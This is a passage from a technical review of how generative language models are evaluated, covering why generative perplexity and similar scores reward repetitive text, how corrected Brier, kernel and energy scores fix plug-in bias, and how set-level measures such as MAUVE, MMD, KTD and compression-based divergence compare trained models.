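| Truncated | infinite | 2.12 |
| Collapsed | infinite | 1.67 |

Generative perplexity ranks the collapsed model first and the truncated model second. It fails for the same reason as the linear score.

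If the divergence stays fixed, lowering entropy by 0.3 nats per token cuts generative perplexity by 26%. Pynadath and colleagues found that changing the temperature between 0.875 and 1.0 was enough to reverse the ranking of three diffusion models. They recommend running each model at many temperatures, plotting generative perplexity against word entropy, and comparing the curves. Word entropy here is the entropy of the token frequencies within one sample, averaged over samples. The method assumes that a model with higher word entropy also has higher entropy over whole texts.

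Subtracting the true entropy H(p) would be cleaner, but nobody can estimate it from a realistic number of samples. Franca and Tong point out that 1,024 long texts will almost all be different, so counting them gives an entropy of about log 1,024 whether the model could write a few thousand texts or billions. Even subtracting the exact entropy would leave the reversed divergence, which does not directly penalize a model for texts it fails to produce.

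A stronger scorer doesn't remove the problem. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored a handful of sample continuations with the newer OLMo2-13B. A continuation made of repetitions and one in very simple language had the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest.

### Any score for single outputs can reward repetition

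The same argument applies to scores other than perplexity. Let s(x) be any score for a single output where higher is better, such as a human rating, a language-model judge's grade or the chance of winning against a fixed set of opponents. If a generator produces x with probability p(x), its average score is Σ p(x)s(x). This average can't exceed the score of the best single output, and a generator that produces only that output reaches the maximum. A better judge may change which output is best, but a generator that always produces that output still gets the highest average score.

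Held-out perplexity is also an average over single texts, but those texts come from q, and a model that puts all its probability on one of them scores very badly on the rest.

Some researchers report word entropy beside generative perplexity, but adding a second score for single outputs has limited benefit. Amin and colleagues conclude that a generator with at most two distinct outputs can reach any optimal trade-off between the scores. If every possible text is a point, with one score on each axis, a generator's average scores lie within the region these points enclose. The best trade-offs lie on the region's edge, which consists of corners and straight lines between two corners. Each corner is a single text, so a generator can reach any point on the edge by mixing at most two texts.

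Jiang, Chen and colleagues also prove that, if all texts have the same length, then for any generator, even a perfect one, some distribution over at most three texts has exactly the same generative perplexity and word entropy. Collecting more samples makes the estimates of these two averages more precise, but the averages still can't distinguish the generator from that distribution.

### Good scores for incoherent text

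Franca and Tong tested how easily text could exploit these scores in practice. They built four samplers that involve no training and never consult the scorer, only counts of common tokens and phrases:

- **Top-64** draws every token independently from the 64 most common ones.
- **Mirror-5000** draws half a text in the same way from the 5,000 most common tokens, then copies it to make the second half.
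- **Periodic-400** lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again from the top until the text is long enough.
- **Phrase bank-5000** strings together random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common.

These are the results on OpenWebText, with real text and two trained diffusion models for comparison:

| Source | Generative perplexity | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
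| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 |

Periodic-400 has a lower generative perplexity than Plaid, a trained model with over a billion parameters, although its text begins with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to", and never forms a sentence. This is probably because the scorer can predict the list once it starts to repeat. If it predicted the repeats perfectly, the first 400 tokens could have a perplexity of about 2,000 and the whole text of 1,024 tokens would still score 19.6. Shorter lists had even lower perplexities. Some scored between 4.73 and 7.14, far below real text, with word entropies in the same range as the trained models'.

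Word entropy misses the failure because it counts tokens within one sample. Periodic-400 produces the same sample every time, but that sample uses 400 different tokens about equally often, so it looks more varied than real text. Word entropy does detect two of the four samplers, Top-64 and Phrase bank-5000, whose values are well below the trained models' range of 5.18 to 5.64.

Periodic-400 has the same token at a given position in every sample, so measuring how much the token at each position varies across samples exposes it. But when Franca and Tong adjusted generative perplexity for this variation, Mirror-5000 scored better than every trained diffusion model, because the first half of its text varies freely and the scorer can predict the second half from the first.

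### What the judges saw

The researchers also asked four language models to compare pairs of anonymous, full-length texts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could pick a winner or call both texts good or both bad. Three judges ranked all four samplers below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, picked no winner in 93% of comparisons and ranked Top-64's random common words third overall.

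So most judges rejected nonsense that had scored well on generative perplexity, but they rejected it for being incoherent. A judge that receives only one text from a generator cannot detect repetition across the generator's texts. Nemotron, the most decisive judge, ranked the diffusion model CoBit-M third among the trained models, while scores that compare whole sets of texts ranked it last. CoBit-M's samples overlapped with one another about ten times as much as real texts do.

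In the smaller human evaluation, nine people made 300 usable comparisons of the first 35 words of texts, which came only from trained models and real pages. They rated two models, ELF-M and Plaid, above real text. Because each source had fewer than 50 comparisons and the excerpts were so short, this mainly shows that those models can start a page fluently.

Among the trained models alone, the rank correlation between generative perplexity and Nemotron's ranking was 0.90. Generative perplexity seems to track fluency when nothing is exploiting it, which may explain why researchers kept using it.

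### Copying one good passage

A reader would immediately recognize Periodic-400 as gibberish. Jiang, Chen and colleagues ran a test with real writing. From 512 OpenWebText passages, they took those with above-average word entropy, picked the one with the lowest generative perplexity, and copied it 512 times. The copies scored better than real text on both usual measures, with a generative perplexity of 6.43 compared with 15.14 and a word entropy of 5.735 compared with 5.443, even though they represent a generator that can write only one text.

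Picking a favorable passage made the improvement large, but even without that choice, the scores can stay nearly the same when variety is lost. In a test with shorter passages, the researchers kept the first 64 of 512 texts and repeated each eight times, which barely changed generative perplexity (from 25.96 to 25.69) or word entropy (from 4.275 to 4.273). Doubling every space between words, which adds only predictable tokens, reduced generative perplexity to 14.31.

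Opposite faults can also cancel out in average word entropy. The researchers combined 205 texts that each repeated a passage with 307 texts stitched together from unrelated ones. The first group had too little entropy and the second too much, so the average was 5.437, almost exactly that of real text, while generative perplexity fell by a quarter.

Trained models can benefit in the same way. DiDi-Instruct, a diffusion model trained to write in few steps, had a generative perplexity 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM's in every comparison by Amin and colleagues. They then gave a language-model judge groups of eight outputs from one model, asking it to grade each output and sort the group by content. The judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven of eight comparisons, with one tie, and found MDLM's outputs more varied in all eight. It could assess variety only because it received several outputs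 together. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences. The quality result is tentative because the study used only 40 outputs per model in each comparison and did not thoroughly check the judge against human ratings.

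## Can a model be scored fairly from samples alone?

Often an evaluator can sample a model's answers but can't read its probabilities. The log, Brier and spherical scores all need the probability the model gave to the observed answer, so the evaluator can't apply them directly. The evaluator could instead ask the model the same question n times and treat the frequencies of its answers as its probabilities, but this substitution, called a plug-in estimate, makes a proper score improper.

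Write p̂ᵢ for the observed frequency of option i. If the evaluator knows the target q, the expected squared distance is

E Σ(p̂ᵢ − qᵢ)² = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n

The first term on the right is the distance the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the variance of the sampled frequencies, which differ from the model's true probabilities by chance. This variance is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and largest for one that spreads its answers evenly, so a model can lower its expected loss by being more concentrated than the target.

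Suppose 10% of people answer yes to a question, and a model outputs yes with probability p. If the model's share of yes answers is estimated from n draws, its expected squared error is (p − 0.1)² + p(1 − p)/n, which is lowest at p = (0.1n − 0.5)/(n − 1). With ten draws, the best-scoring model outputs yes 5.6% of the time. With five draws, it never outputs yes, and its expected error is 0.010, compared with 0.018 for a faithful model, which outputs yes 10% of the time. Even with 100 draws, the best-scoring model outputs yes only 9.6% of the time.

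With more options, the best-scoring model moves every option away from an even split, multiplying its distance from that split by n/(n − 1), unless this would make a probability negative. For the 60/30/10 target, the best model is about 63/30/7 with ten draws and 67/29/4 with five. The four imaginary models have these expected plug-in distances:

| Model | True distance | 2 draws | 5 draws | 10 draws |
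|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 0.270 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| Truncated | 0.015 | 0.243 | 0.106 | 0.061 |
| Uniform | 0.127 | 0.460 | 0.260 | 0.193 |
| Collapsed | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

The truncated model scores better than the faithful one with five draws or fewer per question, and with two draws even the collapsed model does. Asking more questions doesn't fix this. Five draws on each of a thousand similar questions give a very precise average, but the truncated model still scores better.

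### Subtracting the variance

The evaluator can estimate the unwanted term from the same draws, provided there are at least two. On average, Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(n − 1) equals Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so subtracting this estimate from the plug-in distance gives Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² on average. *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2023) uses this correction as its first example of a black-box proper score. Such a score uses only samples from the model and the target, and its expected value is still best when p equals q.

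A corrected distance can be negative. If one of ten draws is a yes and the target is 10%, the plug-in error is zero, and subtracting the correction of 0.09/9 gives a corrected error of −0.01. A faithful model's scores have to average zero, so some must be negative to balance the positive ones. Rounding the negative scores up to zero would reintroduce bias.

Σ pᵢ² is the probability that two independent draws from the model match. The plug-in version, Σ p̂ᵢ², is too high on average because it also pairs each draw with itself, and those pairs always match. With ten draws from the faithful model, it averages 0.514 instead of the true 0.46. The correction removes those pairs, and the match rate among the rest averages 0.46.

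A small number of human respondents adds a similar term on the target's side. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, for a Brier score, correcting for this term doesn't change the ranking of methods because the correction is the same for all of them.

### What a fixed number of draws can estimate

Kimpara and colleagues prove that this kind of exact correction, an unbiased estimate from a fixed number of model draws, exists only for divergences that are polynomials in the model's probabilities. The minimum number of draws is the polynomial's degree, which is the largest number of probabilities multiplied together in any term. The same holds for the target's probabilities and draws from the target.

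One direction follows from writing out the expected loss. The probability of any sequence of n draws is a product of n probabilities. The expected loss is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the loss for that sequence, so it is a polynomial of degree n or less in those probabilities.

For the other direction, every term in a polynomial is the probability of an event the evaluator can count. For example, pᵢ² is the probability that two draws are both i, and pᵢqᵢ is the probability that one draw from the model and one from the target are both i. The evaluator estimates each term by how often its event occurs, then adds the estimates.

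The squared distance between the model's distribution p and the target q, Σ(pᵢ² − 2pᵢqᵢ + qᵢ²), has degree two in each distribution, so it needs two draws from the model and two from the target. The Brier score leaves out qᵢ², which the model can't affect, so it needs only one target draw. The sum of the fourth powers of the differences would need four draws from each.

A single model draw is never enough for a strictly proper score. With one draw, the expected loss is an average of scores for single outputs, so a model can always minimize it by repeating one answer. Generative perplexity can be minimized in the same way. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives an example in which an event happens 25% of the time and the evaluator applies the Brier score to one draw. A model that correctly samples the event 25% of the time has an expected loss of 0.375, while a model that always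 predicts no event has an expected loss of 0.25.

The theorem also rules out many popular measures. Cross-entropy, the expected log score, contains log pᵢ, which isn't a polynomial. The spherical score contains a square root, and total variation contains absolute values. Of the three classic proper scores, only the Brier score has an unbiased estimate from a fixed number of draws.

The plug-in log score is especially flawed because it gives an infinite loss whenever a respondent's answer is missing from the samples. Ten draws from the faithful model have a 35% chance of including no C, and a respondent may then answer C. The same can happen with any fixed number of draws, so the faithful model's expected plug-in loss is always infinite. An evaluator can avoid the infinity by adding a small amount to every count or by fitting a smooth curve to the samples, but the score is still biased, and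 not always in favor of concentrated distributions. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) reports that the uncorrected log score favors forecasts that are too spread out. The paper's correction is exact only when the draws come from a normal distribution.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Four draws are enough for an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between two distributions over all possible sentences, but almost every estimate would be zero. In one of Kimpara and colleagues' experiments, with 10,000 possible outcomes, the average of their estimates came within about 10% of the true distance only after roughly 90,000 draws.

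### Cross-entropy from a random number of draws

Kimpara and colleagues get around the theorem by making the number of draws random. For probabilities between zero and one,

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

If p is the model's probability for the respondent's answer, −log p equals the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k draws from the model all miss that answer, so estimating the kth term takes k draws. With a fixed number of draws n, the evaluator can't estimate any term past the nth. If the evaluator instead draws the sample size from a Poisson distribution, which has no maximum, every term has some chance of being estimated, and the evaluator can weight the terms so that the estimate averages exactly −log p.

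Let α be the average number of draws and h the number that don't match the respondent's answer. The estimate of (1 − p)ᵏ is h(h − 1)…(h − k + 1)/αᵏ. This is zero when h is less than k, so the infinite series for the loss reduces to a finite sum in every run.

The Poisson estimator is unbiased, but this is less useful than it sounds. Suppose a respondent answers C, the faithful model gives C a probability of 10%, and the evaluator plans an average of ten draws. The correct loss is 2.30. A typical run has nine misses (draws other than C) and gives a loss of 1.55. Fewer than one run in a thousand has exactly 20 misses, which gives a loss of 62. The average is correct only because rare, very large losses offset the many small ones. This probably explains why Kimpara and colleagues found that the Poisson estimates were consistently below the true value in their experiments.

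### The two-draw Brier score

The Brier score avoids this problem. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed a score for a model that predicts a vector representing several tokens at once, which a decoder then turns into text. This model can't report the probability of a token, so it has no perplexity. The researchers wrote the Brier score as a reward, 2p(y) − Σ p(x)², where y is the real continuation and x runs over all possible ones. They then estimated it from two independent model draws, x₁ and x₂:

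1. Add one point if x₁ equals y.
2. Add one point if x₂ equals y.
3. Subtract one point if x₁ equals x₂.

The first two steps together average 2p(y), and the third averages Σ p(x)². The total is 1 if at least one draw is correct, 0 if the draws are two different wrong answers, and −1 if they are the same wrong answer.

On the survey question, the collapsed model always answers A. It scores 1 for the 60% of respondents who agree and −1 for the other 40%, for an average of 0.20. The faithful model scores 1 in 67.6% of cases and −1 in 21.6%, for an average of 0.46. Scoring with the full probabilities gives the same averages.

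Two draws give a noisy score, though. The truncated model averages 0.445, 0.015 below the faithful one. With two draws per respondent, an evaluator would need about 25,000 respondents for each model before that gap was twice its standard error. Taking more draws per respondent and averaging over all the pairs reduces the noise without adding bias.

BrierLM, the complete measure, applies this to real documents. At each position, the model receives the preceding text and produces two continuations. The evaluator scores the first token, then the first two, three and four tokens, each time treating the sequence as a single answer that must match exactly. BrierLM is the geometric mean of the four average scores, multiplied by 100. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, Shao and colleagues' largest ordinary Transformer, with 849 million parameters, scored 8.98, and their largest vector-predicting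 model scored 8.53. Even a perfect model would score well below 100, because it could not predict the next four tokens of an article with certainty.

To check the measure, the researchers calculated both BrierLM and cross-entropy throughout the training of their ordinary Transformers. The Pearson correlation was −0.966 and the rank correlation was −0.991. The correlations are negative because better models have higher BrierLM scores and lower cross-entropy. So BrierLM can track ordinary training progress without access to probabilities.

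The comparison is weaker evidence that BrierLM and the log score would agree about other models, because it used one family of models at different stages of training, and most reasonable scores improve as a model learns. It didn't include models with truncated or sharpened distributions, where the log and Brier scores can disagree sharply. Like the Brier score, BrierLM also penalizes a model only weakly for leaving out many rare answers.

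A smaller problem is that the geometric mean is slightly biased, even though each of the four averages in it is an unbiased estimate. This bias shrinks as the number of positions grows. A negative average can also leave BrierLM undefined. A model that always gives the same continuation has a negative average whenever that continuation is correct less than half the time, which is nearly certain for four tokens of ordinary text. An evaluator who suspects this kind of collapse should look at the four scores separately.

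### When no two texts match

BrierLM stops at four tokens. Longer sequences would be difficult to score because two draws would rarely match exactly. If two draws that have agreed so far have a 30% chance of agreeing on the next token, they match on four tokens in 0.8% of pairs, but on 20 tokens only about once in 29 billion pairs. Almost every comparison of 20-token texts would then score zero.

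The expected score hardly separates good models from bad ones either. If the same figures describe the target, a perfect model's expected reward for 20 tokens is about 0.00000000003, while a model that writes random gibberish and almost never repeats itself gets almost zero. The score is still strictly proper, since the perfect model has the higher expected score, but no feasible experiment could detect the difference.

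Repetition is easier to detect. A generator that always writes the same wrong text scores −1, and one that picks evenly from 10,000 wrong texts scores about −0.0001. Even the second generator's repetition would be noticeable in 512 samples, because they contain 130,816 pairs, of which about 13 would match. For long texts, then, exact matching detects duplicates but is almost useless for measuring whether the texts resemble real ones.

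Scoring short continuations of real text is a sensible way around this, because the right next-token distributions imply the right distribution over whole texts. But a real model's small errors can accumulate when it continues from its own output, and BrierLM can't measure this accumulation because it always starts from real text. Exact matching also treats "never" and "no, never" as completely different answers.

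### Replacing matches with distances

A near miss can count for something if the evaluator replaces exact matching with a distance h(x, y) between two outputs. This gives a kernel score:

S(p, y) = E h(X, y) − ½ E h(X, X′)

X and X′ are independent draws from the model, and y is a draw from the target. The first term penalizes outputs that are far from y. The second rewards spread, and without it the best model would always produce the most central output. If h is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for all others, the formula gives half the Brier loss. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) notes that the Brier score is therefore a kernel score, but the log score isn't.

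Not every distance h makes the score proper. Waghmare and Ziegel give the condition: for any set of outputs with weights that add up to zero, the sum of h(x, x′) over all pairs, with each term multiplied by both outputs' weights, must never be positive. The difference between two distributions is such a set of weights. For strict properness, the sum for that difference must be zero only when the two distributions are equal.

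The energy score uses the Euclidean distance between vectors, ‖x − y‖, raised to a power β between 0 and 2. It is strictly proper for distributions under which the average of ‖x‖^β is finite. At β = 2 it reduces to the squared error of the mean, so a model with the right mean but the wrong spread would score as well as one that matches the target distribution.

When outcomes are single numbers and β = 1, the energy score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which weather forecasters use widely. Its divergence adds up the squared differences between the two distributions' cumulative probabilities. If the survey answers A, B and C are ordered and sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, moving ten percentage points from A to B gives a divergence of 0.01, and moving them from A to C gives 0.02. The Brier score treats these two errors as equal.

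The unbiased estimate again leaves out self-pairs. With m draws from the model it is

(1/m) Σ h(Xᵢ, y) − 1/(2m(m − 1)) Σ h(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

The second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. Averaging over all m² pairs would include each draw's zero distance from itself, which understates the model's spread and so favors more concentrated models. Shao and colleagues used the unbiased form to train their vector-predicting model, with eight model draws and 100 target draws at each step. They didn't use it to compare models, because the distances depend on the vector space their encoder learned.

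### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

When the evaluator has a set of target draws as well, the same idea gives a divergence between two distributions. The energy distance for β = 1 is

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ come from the model, and Y and Y′ from the target. If the distributions are equal, the average distance between the two groups equals the average distance within each group, so the total is zero. Otherwise, the average distance between the groups is larger than the average of the two within-group distances.

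Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity k, called a kernel, in place of a distance. Its square is

E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

A kernel k implicitly maps each output to a point in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. MMD is the distance between the model's average point and the target's. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) calls a kernel characteristic if different distributions always have different average points. Such a kernel makes the score strictly proper. If k is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², the squared distance between the two distributions' probabilities.

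A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/λ), where λ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If λ is very small, only near-identical outputs count as similar, and the problem with long texts returns. The result depends almost entirely on the two means when λ is very large. The score is strictly proper for every positive λ, but some differences between distributions can barely affect it. The energy distance has no such scale setting, because doubling every distance only multiplies all the scores by the same factor.

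These divergences are symmetric, so exchanging the model and the target doesn't change them. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper scores with symmetric divergences. KL divergence is not symmetric, which partly explains why held-out and generative perplexity behave so differently.

Kimpara and colleagues are more doubtful about MMD than about the energy distance. They say that MMD can usually be computed only by searching for the function that best separates the two distributions, and so isn't proper in practice. With a fixed kernel, though, the formula above requires no search, and an evaluator can estimate it without bias by averaging over pairs. Their concern seems to apply to versions in which a network learns to separate the samples.

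Distances make it possible to score texts that never match, but only if the chosen distance reflects differences that matter. Evaluators usually measure distances between text embeddings, so the result also depends on what information the embedding network preserves.

### The precedent in weather forecasting

Weather services have faced the same problem for decades. A forecasting center runs its model many times, often from slightly different starting conditions, to produce an ensemble of forecasts. Only one outcome then happens, so the evaluator has perhaps 50 draws from the model and one from the target.

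Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the ensemble members and the observation come from the same distribution. He shows that the usual Brier score and CRPS for ensembles aren't fair. If the weather follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the usual (plug-in) CRPS is best for ensembles drawn with a standard deviation of 0.38 when there are two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The adjusted CRPS, which doesn't pair members with themselves, is best at a standard deviation of 1 for any ensemble with two or more members.

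The adjustment doesn't always change the conclusion. It lowered the CRPS of two seasonal rainfall forecasts from 51 to 49 millimeters a month and from 42 to 39, so their ranking stayed the same. It matters more when the ensembles differ in size, because a plug-in score penalizes the smaller one more. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses the fair CRPS for this reason. Unequal sample sizes can also distort comparisons of language models. With ten draws from the faithful model and 100 from the truncated one, the expected plug-in distances are 0.054 and 0.020, so the truncated model wrongly scores better.

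Forecasters also train models on these scores. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a machine-learning model trained on a loss based on the CRPS. For some variables, the model's 50-member forecasts were more skillful than those of an established physics-based system.

If every ensemble member but one equals the observation, the fair CRPS is the same whatever value the last member takes. Similarly, if one draw is correct, the two-draw Brier score is 1 whatever the other draw is. This doesn't affect properness, which concerns averages over random draws, but it can leave part of a model's output without guidance during training. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes an "almost fair" CRPS that mixes in a little of the ordinary score to prevent this.

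The plug-in score is the right one when the samples themselves are being judged. The scoringrules documentation page *Ensemble forecasts* explains that the package uses this score by default because people making decisions usually see only the ensemble, not the distribution behind it. A company might similarly sell a fixed panel of ten simulated respondents. If the target is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, the best panel has exactly six As, three Bs and one C, and a random sample from a perfect model would usually be worse. The corrected score is for judging the model that produced the panel.

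### The draws have to be independent

All these corrections assume that the draws are independent. Ferro proves that for some kinds of dependence no useful fair score exists, and that a score designed for one kind may be unfair for another. *GenCast* (2023) uses the ordinary CRPS partly because its ensemble members had to reuse a limited set of starting conditions.

*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) shows how training can exploit dependence between ensemble members. Its methods adjust each member using information about the others, and they can improve the adjusted CRPS by making the ensemble too spread out. In an idealized case with nine members and equal amounts of predictable and unpredictable variation, the paper's formula stretches the members' deviations from their average by 26%, even though the original forecasts were reliable.

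A language model that writes several answers in one reply creates the same problem. Suppose a model always replies "A, B" when asked for two answers to the survey question. For 90% of respondents, one of these answers matches theirs, and the two answers never match each other, so the model's average two-draw Brier reward is 0.90. The faithful model, sampled in two separate calls, gets 0.46. The first model never answers C and gives B as often as A, but it scores almost twice as well because its two answers always differ.

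## What do divergences between sets of texts measure?

Long texts almost never match exactly, so an evaluator who compares generated texts with real ones has to describe each text by features that different texts can share. Most methods use an embedding, a vector that a neural network assigns to a text, and then compute a divergence between the two sets of vectors. The result depends on both the features and the divergence, and often more on the features.

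### Zero distance doesn't show equality

Suppose an evaluator of survey answers records only whether each answer is A. A target of 60% A, 30% B and 10% C then becomes 60% A and 40% not A, and so does a model's distribution of 60% A, 10% B and 30% C. The KL divergence between the full distributions is 0.22, but between the grouped distributions it is zero.

Grouping texts never increases the KL divergence between two distributions over them. The full divergence equals the divergence between the group totals plus a weighted average of the divergences within the groups, and grouping drops the within-group part, which is never negative. Replacing texts with vectors, or vectors with clusters, can't increase the divergence either. This rule, the data-processing inequality, holds for all f-divergences, a family of measures that depend on the ratio of the two probabilities and include KL divergence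 and total variation. As Franca and Tong note, a distance between features therefore gives only a lower bound on the divergence between the texts.

Energy distance and MMD aren't f-divergences, and grouping can increase them. For example, merging A and B raises the truncated model's squared distance from 0.015 to 0.02. But no divergence can distinguish two sets of texts whose features have the same distribution.

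An encoder that gave every text its own vector would in principle lose no information, but with a finite sample the evaluator must still treat nearby vectors as alike, which discards detail. Encoders may also process only part of a text. Franca and Tong's MAUVE scores use only the first 512 tokens of 1,024-token texts, so the second half could be gibberish without changing the score. Their Mirror sampler starts copying its own earlier output at about that point, so its low MAUVE score must come from the random words in the first half.

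### MAUVE compares cluster frequencies

Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, describe a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The standard version has four steps:

1. GPT-2-large reads each text, and its internal vector for the last token becomes the text's embedding.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings from both sets into clusters of similar texts.
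3. The evaluator counts the share of each set that falls in each cluster, which gives two distributions like those for a survey question.
4. The evaluator compares both distributions with mixtures of the two and combines the results into one number.

Each mixture has the form r = λq + (1 − λ)p, with λ between 0 and 1. KL(q‖r) is large when real texts fall in clusters where the model's texts are rare, and KL(p‖r) is large when the model writes kinds of text that people rarely write. As λ varies, the two divergences trace a curve. MAUVE converts each divergence x to exp(−cx), where c is a scaling constant that is usually 5, and takes the area under the resulting curve.

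Because r includes some of both distributions, neither divergence can be infinite. At λ = ½, the average of the two is 0.036 for the truncated model, 0.053 for the uniform model and 0.164 for the collapsed model. The models rank in the same order under the Brier score.

MAUVE misses any difference between texts within a cluster, so the number of clusters matters. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021) distinguishes between the error introduced by clustering and the error in estimating cluster shares from a sample. If there are too few clusters, different kinds of text share a cluster and the score is too high, while if there are too many, chance differences in the counts make even two sets of real texts look different.

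For k clusters and n texts, Pillutla and colleagues bound the error of a related score by a quantity that scales as √(k/n) + k/n + 1/k. Balancing the first and last terms suggests a k near the cube root of n, or about 17 clusters for 5,000 texts. The usual choice is a tenth of n, or 500 clusters. The bound leaves out constants and assumes an ideal clustering, so it doesn't show that 500 is wrong, but theory gives little support for it.

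Jiang and colleagues scored sets of 512 texts using 16, 32 and 64 clusters. Real text scored 0.995, 0.984 and 0.931, respectively, while 64 real texts repeated eight times scored 0.680, 0.204 and 0.018. With 16 clusters, an evaluator could mistake severe repetition for the output of a mediocre model.

The number of clusters normally depends on the number of texts, so a smaller sample also means coarser clusters. The documentation for the *MAUVE* software package warns that small samples are "biased towards optimism" and recommends at least a few thousand texts on each side. Franca and Tong found that every model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024. With the smaller sample on OpenWebText, the gap between the best and worst trained models shrank from 0.62 to 0.36, and a diffusion model called Duo rose from eighth place to fourth. Kimpara and colleagues' theorem rules out an exact correction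 for this bias with a fixed number of texts, because KL divergence contains logarithms.

### Fréchet distance, energy distance and MMD

The Fréchet distance, a standard score for generated images, needs no clusters. The evaluator fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each set of embeddings, with mean m and covariance C, and computes

‖m_q − m_p‖² + tr(C_q + C_p − 2(C_q C_p)^½)

In one dimension, this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It ignores everything else about the two distributions. If the real embeddings are split equally between −1 and +1, and the model's follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the distance is zero, even though the model often produces text with embeddings near 0 and no real text has embeddings there.

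The usual estimate is biased because the means of two samples differ by chance, and squaring turns any difference into a positive number. This part of the bias shrinks as the samples grow. The covariance is harder to estimate because GPT-2-large's vectors have 1,280 dimensions, so 1,024 texts can't determine the full matrix. Pillutla and colleagues also found that the Fréchet distance to human writing was smaller for longer generated texts, although the quality of their models' text fell with length.

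Energy distance and MMD compare the vectors directly, without assuming that their distribution has a particular shape. Unlike MAUVE and the Fréchet distance, both have unbiased estimators, so the average estimate doesn't change with the number of texts.

MMD is weak at detecting rare errors. If a fraction ε of a model's outputs are bad and the rest match the target, the squared MMD between the model and the target is ε² times the squared MMD between the bad outputs and the target. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is at most 2ε² with a Gaussian kernel. A model that writes nonsense 1% of the time and is otherwise perfect therefore has a squared MMD of at most 0.0002. The same limit applies to a model that omits a kind of text making up 1% of the target but is otherwise accurate, even though its KL divergence can be infinite.

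### Kernel Text Discrepancy describes the tokens within a text

Jiang and colleagues' Open CDLM benchmark uses Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), a squared MMD with a more detailed description of each text. GPT-2-large produces a vector for every token. The evaluator projects these vectors onto 128 random directions. For each direction, it sorts the values, splits them into 64 equal groups and averages each group. These 8,192 averages describe how the tokens of one text vary. The evaluator then appends the last token's vector, scales the two parts so that the averages contribute three quarters of the squared distance and the last token's vector one quarter, and applies a Gaussian kernel.

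The 8,192 numbers don't record the order of the token vectors. Word order affects KTD only because each vector GPT-2 computes depends on the preceding words.

KTD is unbiased if the samples are independent and the evaluator sets the kernel's width using separate real texts. Like the corrected distances for survey answers, it can be slightly negative.

### Jeffreys coding divergence uses compression

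A compressor tuned to one kind of text needs extra bits to encode another. With ideal compressors, the average number of extra bits is the KL divergence. Franca and Tong's Jeffreys coding divergence (JCD) applies this idea to the raw bytes of a text, without an embedding. The evaluator fits one compressor to 512 real texts and another to 512 generated ones, then runs both on 512 further texts from each source. This gives two measurements:

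- **Coverage:** how many more bits per byte the generated-text compressor needs for real text than the real-text compressor does.
- **Fidelity:** how many more bits per byte the real-text compressor needs for generated text than the generated-text compressor does.

JCD is the average of coverage and fidelity, but the two are more informative separately. Plaid has similar values for both, 0.085 and 0.075. ELF-M has 0.181 for coverage and 0.050 for fidelity, which suggests that its texts look realistic but leave out much of the variety of real writing.

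The compressors predict each bit from at most the previous 20 bits, or two and a half bytes, so a generator could do well by reproducing common letter patterns even if it never wrote a sensible sentence. JCD also depends on the number of texts, because the compressors learn from finite samples and use a default guess in contexts they haven't seen. Franca and Tong treat it as a rough proxy for the KL divergence between whole texts, not as a bound on it.

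Pillutla and colleagues' results are another reason not to rely only on scores that don't use learned features. They computed MAUVE from overlaps between strings of tokens and compared the resulting rankings with people's judgments of how human-like the texts were. The rank correlation was 0.50 for one kind of overlap and 0.29 for another, compared with 0.86 for GPT-2 embeddings. The string versions used at most 800 texts, so small samples may explain part of the gap.

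### A new ranking of trained models

Franca and Tong scored 1,024 texts from each of 12 trained models and four training-free samplers on OpenWebText. These are the results for some of them. Higher is better for MAUVE, and lower is better for the other metrics.

| Source | Generative perplexity | MAUVE | Energy distance | Fréchet | MMD | JCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 0.925 | 0.411 | 372.2 | 0.047 | 0.113 |
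| RePlaid | 70.6 | 0.871 | 0.393 | 368.8 | 0.033 | 0.136 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 0.896 | 0.433 | 396.9 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
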